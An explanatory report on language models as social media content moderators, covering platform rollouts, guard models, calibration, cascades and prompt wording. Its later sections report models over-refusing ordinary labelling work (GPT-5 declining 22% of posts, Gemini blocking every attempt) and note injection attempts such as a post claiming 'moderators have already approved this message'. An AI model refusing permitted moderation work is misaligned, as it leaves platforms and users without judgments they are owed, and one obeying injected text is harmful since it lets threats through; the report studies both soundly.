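# Language models as content moderators: who checks their wrongful removals, refusals and misses

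## How platforms moderate posts, and what changes when a language model decides

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against its rules and acting on the posts and accounts that break them. Large social networks have long used both software and paid human reviewers to do this. Since about 2024, several have started to give part of the work to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-documented case is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 it announced that more advanced AI would take over work from its outside contractors, and in June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review.

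*Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a primer from the civil-society group ECNL, quotes the definition of moderation in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties of explanation, appeal, reporting and audit for online platforms. The definition includes deleting a post, demoting it, cutting off the money it earns and suspending the account behind it.

### From a written rule to an action

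Platforms moderate posts against written rules, which Meta calls Community Standards and TikTok calls Community Guidelines. Software checks posts first because both companies receive far more than people could read. Users of Facebook and Instagram post billions of items a day, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), while Meta's *Detecting violations* puts the number of reviewers at over 15,000. Even at one billion posts a day, each reviewer would have to judge more than 60,000 of them.

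TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), written for California's attorney general, describes how the platform moderates videos. Software checks a video before it is published. If the software finds nothing, the video appears. If it finds a likely violation with high confidence, it removes the video with no person involved, which TikTok reserves for clear-cut matters such as nudity. Less certain cases go to a human moderator. A published video may be reviewed again if a user reports it or its view count climbs. When TikTok removes a video, it notifies the person who posted it and gives a reason. That person may appeal, and human moderators decide the appeal.

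Removing a post is one of several actions a platform can take. TikTok can also bar a video from its main recommendation feed, make it harder to find in search, suspend some of an account's features, issue a warning or ban the account. YouTube takes down a channel after three strikes or one case of severe abuse.

According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), the company uses one model to predict whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a second system to act on the prediction by deleting the post, demoting it or sending it to a reviewer. The prediction is typically a score, and the company picks the threshold above which it acts. The same model can therefore lead to strict or lenient moderation, depending on a threshold that users never see.

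Platforms also choose how actively to search for violations. In January 2025 Meta decided to focus its own searches on illegal and severe violations and rely more on user reports for the rest. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

### Classifiers, people and language models

The older kind of software is the classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories. It learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled "violates" or "does not violate", picking up whatever patterns separate the two groups without ever receiving the rule itself.

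Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, is probably the most widely used example. A website sent it a short text and got back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", roughly meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe its weaknesses in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. It scored each text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation, and it ignored everything after the first 501 characters. Jigsaw found in early tests that it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, most likely because the identity word appeared so often in abusive training examples. A score of 0.8 also didn't mean an 80% chance that a comment was toxic, because Jigsaw had scaled the scores on a dataset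 that was half toxic, unlike real comment sections.

Perspective shuts down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers will be unable to re-run published results that depend on Perspective's scores.

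A human reviewer can read the rule, look through the thread and notice that two people are joking. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) gave bullying as the type of case that needed a person, because so much depends on context. Reviewers also produced the labels used to train the classifiers. But human review is slow and expensive, reviewers disagree with one another, and the work can harm them.

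Unlike a classifier, a language model receives the rule itself, written in ordinary language (the policy prompt), along with the post. It returns a verdict, with reasons if the prompt asks for them. When the rule changes, the platform edits the prompt, whereas a classifier would need new labelled examples. OpenAI has claimed, in a passage that Wisniak quotes, that GPT-4 cut the time for a policy change from months to hours.

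In practice the distinction is less clear. Meta's moderation models learned partly from human reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times report. A model trained this way may well pick up the reviewers' habits as well as the text of the rule. Cost also affects which posts the model handles. Wisniak describes a layered arrangement in which cheap, simple tools keep catching spam and the language model gets the harder cases. In such a system the model mostly takes over the human reviewer's role, while the classifier keeps its own.

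### Wrongful removals, misses and refusals

Suppose a platform bans threats of violence but lets people quote threats to condemn them. Here are three invented posts.

A wrongful removal, or false positive, is action against a post or account that did not break the rules. If a user writes "I will murder you if you tell me how it ends" under a friend's photo of a novel, nobody is in danger, and taking the post down would be a wrongful removal.

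Another user posts a neighbour's name and street and adds, "he should sleep lightly this week." The post is a threat, though it contains no violent words. If the platform leaves it up, that error is a miss, or false negative.

The third user quotes rape threats from her inbox to show what she receives. The rule permits this, but the moderating model was trained to avoid such language, so it returns an apology instead of a verdict. This is called a model refusal. The term also covers cases where a safety filter blocks the request before the model can answer.

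| | The post broke the rule | The post did not break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **The platform acts on it** | Correct removal | Wrongful removal (false positive) |
| **The platform leaves it alone** | Miss (false negative) | Correctly left up |

The table has no cell for refusals, so whether the third post stays up after a refusal depends on the platform's default. If unjudged posts stay up, the refusal does no harm here, but it would be a miss if the post were a real threat. If unjudged posts stay hidden, the woman's post is wrongly removed without anyone having decided to remove it. The platform can also pass unjudged posts to a person, as long as it employs enough people.

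The column headings depend on whether a post broke a rule, which companies cannot measure directly. They instead rely on the judgment of their best reviewers, who sometimes disagree. The standard is also the platform's own rule, so a post removed by correctly applying a bad rule does not count as a wrongful removal in this sense.

For any given model, reducing missed violations increases wrongful removals, and vice versa. Lowering the threshold for removal takes down more threats, but also more jokes about novels. Meta's 2022 page gives an example from health misinformation: a false headline, a screenshot of it, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. Software that matches loosely enough to catch the screenshot may also remove the true version. Only a better decision-maker can reduce both errors at once, and Meta says it now has one.

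### Meta's rollout and the other platforms

Meta said in February 2024 that it had begun testing language models trained on its Community Standards. It also used them to remove very likely harmless posts from the review queue. In January 2025 it added a second use, getting a "second opinion" from the models on some posts before it acted, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. In both roles the model could keep a post up but could not take one down by itself.

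On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) went much further, promising to deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and to rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that LLMs underlie the new tools, though Meta's post does not use the words "language model". Meta said the systems suit repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing tactics. It also said they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but that figure does not show how well they work in each language.

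Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists the work that will stay with people. Staff write the policies, train and test the models, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and inform law enforcement where the law requires it. Users can still appeal the removal of a single post, but Meta does not promise that a person will decide the appeal. Meta promises to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where the technology has consistently beaten the existing systems in all its tests.

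By late June the timetable looked much shorter. According to heise online, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over more than half of all human review requests and would handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, overstated this by applying the 90% to all content review, whereas The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also limits it to some content types. The "more than half" figure covers only requests for human review. Meta's software was already making most removals without such requests, so the models are taking over the harder cases that remained.

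The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars a year and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denies that cost is the reason and cites internal tests in which the models found more violations and made fewer errors than people did. The company also told staff to move from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Insiders complained that the rollout was too fast and that the models were blocking harmless posts.

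In November, employees made similar complaints to the Guardian, describing "skeleton teams", some at half their former size, and systems that miss nuance, particularly outside English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports both their account and Meta's reply, in which the company repeats the test results and notes that users can appeal. The anonymous staff see the failures that reach them but cannot say how common they are. Meta's averages could be accurate even if its systems perform badly in particular languages or under particular rules.

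TikTok describes smaller steps. It wrote of "piloting" language models in its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025), and by April 2026 it told California that it was "starting to use" them, claiming they can be faster, more precise and more consistent than human moderation. In one use, a model extracts the factual claims from a video so that a moderator can check each one and make the decision. TikTok had little human review left to replace, since its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, which covers the company's reporting under the DSA.

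Volunteers run more than 100,000 Reddit communities under their own local rules. *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Rules Hub uses language models to enforce those rules by intent, and will in time replace the enforcement functions of Automod, an older keyword tool. Moderators choose which rules the system enforces and whether it queues, filters or removes a post. They can preview the results before switching it on and read the logs afterwards, according to Social Media Today, which reported a trial in around 700 communities. Facebook users have no comparable view of the system that moderates their posts.

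### The case for the change

One argument for automated moderation is that it reduces how much violent and sexual material human reviewers have to watch. TikTok reports that the number of videos its moderators removed as shocking or graphic fell by 60% during 2024 as its technology took on more of them. TikTok was still only piloting language models in late 2025, so older tools presumably account for most of the drop. Language models that can handle harder material should reduce reviewers' exposure further.

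Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote that language models could reduce wrongful removals, enforce rules at a scale that human review cannot reach, and improve moderation in languages that platforms have neglected. They also worried about models deciding what may be said "without human rights considerations necessarily at their core", and they asked Meta to publish its test results.

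Better explanations may be the most underrated gain. The DSA requires platforms to tell users why they acted. A classifier can supply little beyond a category and a score, while a language model can cite the words in the post and the clause of the rule they fall under. Wisniak suggests that a platform could also offer the user an instant appeal before taking the post down, or prompt them to rephrase before publishing. The stated reason may not be what produced the verdict, but it gives the user something specific to contest.

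Another change is the use of context, the main thing classifiers lacked. In one of Meta's examples from March, the system recognised an account takeover from the combination of a login from a new location, a changed password and some edits to the profile, each innocent by itself. The example is persuasive for fraud, but all the early results that Meta published with the announcement come from scams, impersonation, account security and sexual solicitation. None concerns hate speech, bullying or satire, where meaning depends on who is speaking to whom and a wrongful removal silences someone's opinion. Wisniak found in April 2025 that accuracy drops sharply on such material, and knew of no independent study that confirmed the companies' accuracy claims. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board discloses that it has had early, confidential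 access to Meta's system and promises a report that will draw on it.

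## How a written rule becomes a verdict

Suppose a user posts a neighbour's name and street and adds "he should sleep lightly this week." For a language model to judge the post, the platform must give it a text containing the post, the rule, and as much context as the platform chooses to include, such as the thread above the post or earlier messages between the two people. The model has no other information about the case. Without the thread, the text may not show whether the two men have been fighting over a fence for months or the neighbour has a newborn and the user is teasing him.

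*ShieldGemma* (2024), a paper on Google's moderation models of the same name, includes a very simple prompt. It tells the model that it is a policy expert, shows it the content, states one rule in a sentence and asks whether the content violates that rule. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No". Prompts for larger rulebooks describe both violating and allowed content. One in *CourtGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt safety models to new rules, lists violating content (labelled 1) and allowed content (labelled 0) under each category. Medical advice without a disclaimer gets a 1, and general educational information gets a 0. In a rule on threats, a platform would list quoting a threat to condemn it as allowed.

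The model returns a word, a number or a written explanation. Ordinary software compares that result with the platform's threshold, then leaves the post up, acts on it or queues it for a person to review. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for its free moderation service, advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocking decisions.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify, compares prompting a model with a written policy to the older method of training a classifier on human labels. The researchers point out that one annotator's misreading of the rule has little effect on a classifier, because thousands of other labels outweigh it. A policy prompt has no such dataset behind it, so a badly phrased sentence can affect every post the model judges.

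### Four designs

| Design | Examples | Whose rule it applies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with a policy prompt | GPT-4o-mini | The platform's | Text, such as the name of a category |
| Guard model | Llama Guard, WildGuard | Mainly the developer's list of harms | "Safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a category |
| Scoring model | ShieldGemma, OpenAI's moderation service | Mainly the developer's definition of each harm | A number between 0 and 1 for each harm |
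| Reasoning model with a supplied rule | gpt-oss-safeguard | The platform's | A verdict with written reasoning |

Prompting a general-purpose model is the easiest method to set up, since the platform only has to write the rule down. But Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) explain in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the platform's rule is one of several layers of rules. Developers design their models to put the developer's own instructions above those of the companies that build on the model. A platform that permits graphic testimony from a war may therefore find that the model flags it anyway or declines to answer.

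Guard models come with a list of harms. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained a small language model as a guard, using part of a set of 13,997 labelled chatbot prompts and responses. The model's own prompt lists six harm categories. To teach the model to apply only the categories listed, the developers deleted the violated category from some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". Platforms can therefore substitute their own categories, though the model works best with the original ones.

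Those original categories suit chatbots better than social media. Under Llama Guard's self-harm rule, any response to a person who expresses suicidal intent is inappropriate unless it links to health resources, "even if entirely supportive". That rule is defensible for a chatbot, but on a social network it would mark a friend's reply of "I'm coming over right now" as unsafe.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) covers 13 risk categories and describes a model trained to detect harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. GPT-4 labelled part of the training data. When people checked 500 sampled items, they agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for harmful prompts but only 82% of those for harmful responses. Human annotators also agreed with one another only moderately on what was harmful, so some of that gap reflects hard cases rather than GPT-4's errors.

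OpenAI's moderation service scores text or images in 13 categories, and developers cannot give it their own rules. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well the scores separate violating text from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The figure is 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment, the category that the post about the neighbour belongs to. The service does not support images in its hate and harassment categories, so a racist cartoon sent without text gets a hate score of 0.

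The newest design combines a platform's own rule with a model built for moderation. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes that anyone can download. The model takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). In March 2026 the company added ready-made policy prompts on teen safety (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). A platform that copies those prompts also adopts OpenAI's view of what should be allowed.

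In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% when it had to apply several policies at once, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. These scores are low partly because an answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy. With five policies and unrelated errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. The untuned model's score of 32.5% is a more informative comparison, because it shows that training a model specifically to apply supplied rules helps a good deal. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, which is a reason for platforms to keep them for rules that rarely change.

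Several newer systems use the same approach to try to stop the model from falling back on its own idea of harm. Dave Willner, who was OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, and Samidh Chakrabarti built a smaller model called COPE. They trained it on different content policies and the verdicts that follow from each for a set of examples, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). *SingGuard* (2026) also uses training content whose correct label changes with the active rule. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) extends the approach to images, so that a sexual image passes under a policy that allows it and fails under a stricter one.

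Written reasoning makes a verdict easier to check, but it may not explain the verdict. ShieldGemma's prompt asks for "Yes" or "No" before the reasoning, and its score comes from that first word, so the reasoning cannot affect the score. SingGuard's developers found that a quick first label biased the later reasoning towards that label, and they changed the training to reduce this effect. gpt-oss-safeguard reasons before it answers, but OpenAI warns that its reasoning can include invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy it was asked to apply. A platform that copies such reasoning into its notice to a user could cite a rule that does not exist.

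### Scores and thresholds

At each step, a language model assigns a raw score to every word it could write next, and a higher score makes the word more likely. To turn this into a probability that the post breaks the rule, the software takes the scores for "yes" and "no" and ignores the rest:

P = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

Here "yes" and "no" stand for the raw scores of those two words, and e is about 2.718. If the model gives "yes" a 3 and "no" a 1 for the post about the neighbour, P is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. Only the gap between the two scores matters, so 13 and 11 would give the same result.

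Llama Guard's score comes from its first word, "safe" or "unsafe", in much the same way. ShieldGemma's formula has two extra settings. One, the temperature, divides the raw scores before the calculation, so raising it pulls P towards 0.5. At a temperature of 2, the same post would score 0.73. Google's team set the temperature to 1 and the other setting to 0 in its tests, which gives the formula above.

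ShieldGemma checks one rule at a time, and the team takes the highest score across all the harm types as the overall verdict. Each rule a platform adds this way brings another chance of a wrongful removal. If ten rules each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts, and their errors were unrelated, together they would flag nearly 10%.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the platform removes the post, it is wrong with probability 1 − P and incurs C_removal, the cost of a wrongful removal. If it leaves the post up, it is wrong with probability P and incurs C_miss, the cost of a miss. Removal has the lower expected cost when

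(1 − P) × C_removal < P × C_miss

which rearranges to

P > C_removal / (C_removal + C_miss)

If a wrongful removal does four times as much harm as a miss, the threshold for removal is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the platform removes the post about the neighbour. If a miss does four times as much harm, which seems closer to the truth for a threat against a named person, the threshold is 0.2. Weighing these harms is a value judgment, and there is no good reason for threats and swear words to share a threshold.

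The platform can also send the post to a person. Suppose a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, the cost of a review is equivalent to 0.2 misses, and the reviewer is always right. Review is then better than leaving the post up if P is above 0.2, and better than removing it if P is below 0.95, so posts between those values should go to a person. If a review costs the equivalent of 0.5 misses, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.875, and at 0.8 misses it disappears. Mistakes by reviewers narrow it further. A company that decides human review is too expensive will therefore automate more of its doubtful cases even if its model has not improved.

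Models can also help a platform use its reviewers better. Wisniak cites a pilot in which Google researchers used language models to support human reviewers working through a live queue. The researchers reported a 41.5% improvement in the use of reviewers' capacity, and gains of 9 to 11 percentage points in both precision and the share of violations found.

Neumann and colleagues want people involved in every decision, arguing that a model should only assist human judgment because it cannot take responsibility for what it does. No large platform could staff that for every post it checks. Human review is more realistic for removals in doubtful cases, where, by the calculation above, it is also the better choice unless reviews are very expensive.

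### When the scores are wrong

The threshold formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of posts scored 0.9 break the rule. If only 60% of them do, a platform with a threshold of 0.8 still removes them all. Following the formula then causes an expected harm of 0.4 × 4, or 1.6, per post, more than twice the 0.6 expected from leaving the post up.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests nine guard models on 12 public datasets. It groups each model's predictions by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of predictions that were correct. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error. A model that is 95% confident on average but right only 75% of the time has an error of at least 20%.

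All nine models had average errors above 10%, which Liu and colleagues consider poor. The lowest were 14.4% for judging what users write to a chatbot (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging the chatbot's responses (MD-Judge). The models were typically overconfident, and several made most of their predictions with a confidence between 90% and 100%. This is a particular problem for a platform that wants to send uncertain cases to people, because such a model marks very few cases as uncertain.

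Each model's error also varies widely between datasets. One of the 12 consists of web text and is probably the closest to social media posts. On that dataset, WildGuard had the highest error of the six models tested, at 33.8%, although its average was the lowest. The original Llama Guard had the highest average error but did best on the web text, at 9.0%. A platform therefore has to measure calibration on its own posts rather than choose a model from the published averages.

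A model that classifies content well can still be poorly calibrated. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, WildGuard scored 92.8% on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of violations caught, but its calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 34.9%. Developers can partly fix this by adjusting the temperature until confidence matches accuracy on a labelled sample. Another method, contextual calibration, needs no labels and corrects for the model's lean towards one answer before it has read any content. Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration worked better for users' prompts, while temperature adjustment worked better for chatbots' responses.

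Those guard models date from 2023 and 2024, but calibration remains an issue for users of newer services. OpenAI announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that its scores now reflected real probabilities more accurately and would be much more consistent across future models. OpenAI is more cautious in its current documentation. It plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time". A platform that keeps its threshold at 0.8 could start removing different posts after an upgrade.

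Even a perfectly calibrated score only gives the probability that content meets a particular definition, which may differ from the platform's rule. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence. That is reasonable as a probability that the image shows violence, because the category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. But most platforms allow war films, and if a platform's rule bans only gratuitous gore, no threshold on that score will enforce it properly.

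### Cheap filters and expensive judges

In what engineers call a "cascade", cheap tools pass only the harder posts to a large model, partly to save money and time. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, gives sarcasm and complex harassment as examples of these harder posts.

The weakness of a cascade is that the large model never receives the posts that the filter clears. Suppose the filter sends the large model 90% of violating posts, and the large model correctly identifies 95% of those. The system catches 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. Replacing the large model with a perfect one would raise this only to 90%. Testing the large model on the posts it receives will not reveal the 10% that the filter missed, so a company's accuracy figure for a new model may not account for them. To find them, the platform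 has to send a random sample of cleared posts to the large model.

Those missed posts are also unlikely to be a random selection. The post about the neighbour contains no violent words, so a simple filter may well give it a low score and let it through, even though a large model could have used the context to recognise the threat. The cascade relies on the small model being uncertain about the posts it would misjudge, so it fails when the small model is confidently wrong. Meta's early use of language models to take very likely harmless posts out of the review queue carries a similar risk, because any threat the model misjudges loses its chance of human review.

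Wrongful removals can also bypass the more accurate large model. If the first filter can remove posts by itself when its score is high, as TikTok's software can, only an appeal can restore the posts it removes by mistake.

OpenAI's own cascade reduces the problem by giving the filter an easier task. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out texts on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then determines which of them break the rules. Recognising that a text is about self-harm is much easier than telling a cry for help from encouragement. The filters have high recall, so they miss few relevant texts, but they also send many harmless ones on to Safety Reasoner. This can require considerable computing power. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches.

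OpenAI also sometimes runs the slower model in the background so that users don't have to wait. On a social network, this would mean publishing a post first and having the slower model judge it afterwards. A real threat could stay up for a while, but harmless posts would not be held back.

Some newer guards put the cascade inside a single model. In SingGuard's hybrid mode, the model first answers "safe" or "unsafe", stops there if it is confident, and otherwise continues to reason. A slow mode checks the content rule by rule. *LPG* (2026) describes a model that saves time by first analysing the intent behind the content and then examining only the rules that look relevant. These shortcuts carry the risks of any cascade on a smaller scale. An overconfident model stops too early, and a rule that the model wrongly considers irrelevant is never applied.

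### How much the wording matters

Palla and colleagues tested how much the phrasing of a rule affects the verdict. They used 2,115 requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists. Human moderators had sorted these into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". GPT-4o-mini then sorted the same requests under several versions of the policy, which had nearly the same content but differed in punctuation, length or layout.

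A prompt version with bullet points and sections had the highest accuracy, and a wordy one had the lowest. Two others, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, had nearly the same accuracy, at 78.90% and 78.97%. But they produced different verdicts on some of the same requests, and their accuracy differed from category to category. A company that looked only at the averages would miss these differences and treat the two prompts as interchangeable. Two prompts that are each wrong about 21% of the time could in theory disagree on as many as 42% of requests, if they never made a mistake on the same one.

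GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, and the much stronger models of late 2026 may well be more consistent. The problem also occurs outside playlists. Kath and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jaremko in which the same model rated an implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another.

Wording can also improve verdicts. Palla and colleagues found that accuracy rose on average as they added facts and examples to the policy, though not equally in every category, so the wordy version probably failed because of its padding, not its length. Bernard reports that Kristina Gligoric and her collaborators tested language models, including the most recent commercial ones at the time, and found that in at least 15% to 20% of cases the models failed to distinguish posts that quote a prohibited view to oppose it from posts that express it. Such errors matter for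 the woman who quotes rape threats from her inbox. Prompts that asked the model to reason step by step reduced them substantially.

The model also reads the post itself, whose author may try to influence the verdict. A user could add "moderators have already approved this message" to a threat. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that receive their policy in the prompt, includes a prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard that puts the policy and the content in separate channels. OpenAI trained the model to give the policy's channel priority, but the separation is imperfect. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model passed 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, and both did worse than the general models they were built from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, so the rates for moderation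 could differ.

Palla et al. and Neumann et al. both recommend sensitivity tests, in which a platform runs the same posts through several versions of a prompt before adopting one. These tests are inexpensive to run with a language model. Posts that get different verdicts from different versions would also be good candidates for human review, since they show uncertainty that an overconfident score hides.

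Palla and colleagues also propose that companies keep a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to a prompt and the reason for it. Without one, a company might leave a post up in March, remove a nearly identical one in April under the same published rule, and be unable to explain why.

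## When the model declines to judge a post

A policy prompt works only if the model answers it. If the model declines to judge the post by the woman quoting rape threats sent to her inbox, the platform's software still has to do something with it.

### Why a model refuses to label

Alignment training teaches a model to decline certain requests, many of which contain slurs, threats or sexual violence. A moderation request contains the same kind of material because the platform pastes the post into it, so the model may react to the post instead of the question about it.

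For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025), Patel, Mehta and Blackburn asked eight open models whether tweets were antisemitic. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, sometimes replied that it could not create content that promotes antisemitism, even though it had only been asked to judge a tweet. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) calls it "over-refusal" when a model declines a harmless task, even if the task involves harmful text.

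Some researchers want models to stop when a harmless task involves harmful text. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, compare the model to a professional translator, whose code of ethics forbids translating material that could harm the public. They gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts with tasks such as translating and summarising, and they criticise GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro for often doing the tasks anyway. This is a reasonable worry about a weapons manual, since a translation gives more people access to it. But labelling a post doesn't spread it, and moderators have to read harmful text to do their job. Chu and colleagues did not test labelling, but training a model to stop at any harmful text would probably make it a worse moderator.

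A provider's safety filter can also block the request before the model answers. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked that model to classify memes, and 144 of its 487 usable responses (30%) were refusals. They then sent the 144 images again without the text. The model refused 72, so the researchers attributed those refusals to the image and the other 72 to the text. They concluded that separate filters for images and text were overriding the model's reasoning. The test doesn't quite establish that, because the second request also used a much simpler prompt, and a model can produce the same refusal message without any filter. But some of the images that triggered refusals were plainly harmless, including a Pride parade and a photo of Ethiopian Jews.

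The cause of a refusal matters because a platform can rewrite its own prompt but may need the provider's help to change a filter.

### Four outputs that a log can confuse

An explicit refusal is a reply in which the model declines, such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that."

A blocked request usually produces an error message or a code. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) lists several, including "Content Exists Risk" from DeepSeek and an "Invalid prompt" message from GPT-5 that cites safety reasons. Some refusals in that study happened only because the text was too long, so the researchers shortened it and tried again.

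Some answers look like verdicts but are evasive. Patel and colleagues asked for "Yes" or "No" and sometimes got "Potentially" or "Cannot be determined without context", mostly from Google's Gemma models. Some of these answers may be right. A model that sees "he should sleep lightly this week" without the thread above it has good reason to ask for more context, and the platform could supply the thread and ask again.

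An "unsafe" label that reflects no judgment of the post is the hardest output to spot, because in a log it would look like an ordinary verdict. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran the guard model WildGuard on posts containing slurs. It flagged every post in which community members had judged the slur to be reclaimed, and nearly every abusive one too, so its label was almost useless for telling them apart. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to check requests to chatbots, which may explain the result better than the model declining to judge. A platform can only discover the problem by testing the model on posts that it knows to be legitimate.

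Searching the log for apologies misses many refusals, even explicit ones. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a search for stock phrases found only 36% of the refusals in 50 hand-labelled responses. A guard model found 84%, but it also mistook 12% of the ordinary answers for refusals. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Is Not Scored* that their filter had missed 20 refusals because the model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the filter matched only a straight one.

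It is safer to define the permitted verdicts and count every other reply as "no verdict". The prompt should also offer "no verdict" as an answer, because if the model may reply only "remove" or "allow", some refusals could turn into removals that nobody can identify afterwards.

### How often models refuse

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial models on 1,178 posts that combine an image with text. Some were real tweets, and others had captions a model wrote to make the cases difficult. Each model had to name the type of hate in the post, if there was any. GPT-5 refused 261 posts, or 22%. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models refused none, and three Qwen models refused four each. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o, so newer models don't always refuse less.

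GPT-5 refused to judge 33% of the hateful posts (152 of 462) and 15% of the harmless ones (109 of 716). Among the harmless posts, it refused only one of about 360 in which neither the text nor the image was hateful. It refused nearly half (90 of roughly 185) of those in which the text alone would have been hateful but the whole post was not, for example because it condemned or mocked the hatred. A post in which a woman quotes her abusers belongs to this second group.

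In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge which of two chatbot responses was more heavily moderated. They had collected the responses from ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash in October 2025, using 100 sensitive statements. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the task, but Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every attempt, citing safety. The test used chatbot responses rather than social media posts, and the researchers mention the blocking in a short note that doesn't give the number of attempts.

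Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash is one of the models that refused none of the 1,178 posts in the test by Sun and colleagues. The two tests differed in their prompts and material, and perhaps in their filter settings. A platform therefore has to measure a model's refusal rate with its own prompt and posts rather than rely on a published rate.

Other studies report lower rates. Patel and colleagues tested models on 11,315 tweets with five prompts. Averaged over the prompts, 3.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses were unusable, often because it refused, compared with 15.3% of Gemma 3 12B's, mostly because of unclear labels. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to classify 34 of 800 responses (4.25%) that other models had given to harmful requests.

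Newer models still have this problem. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a similar task for Claude Opus 5. The researchers explained in the prompt that the text already existed and that refusing to label it would prevent no harm, but the model still declined some items. They passed those to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and labelled by hand any that it also declined. They do not report how many there were.

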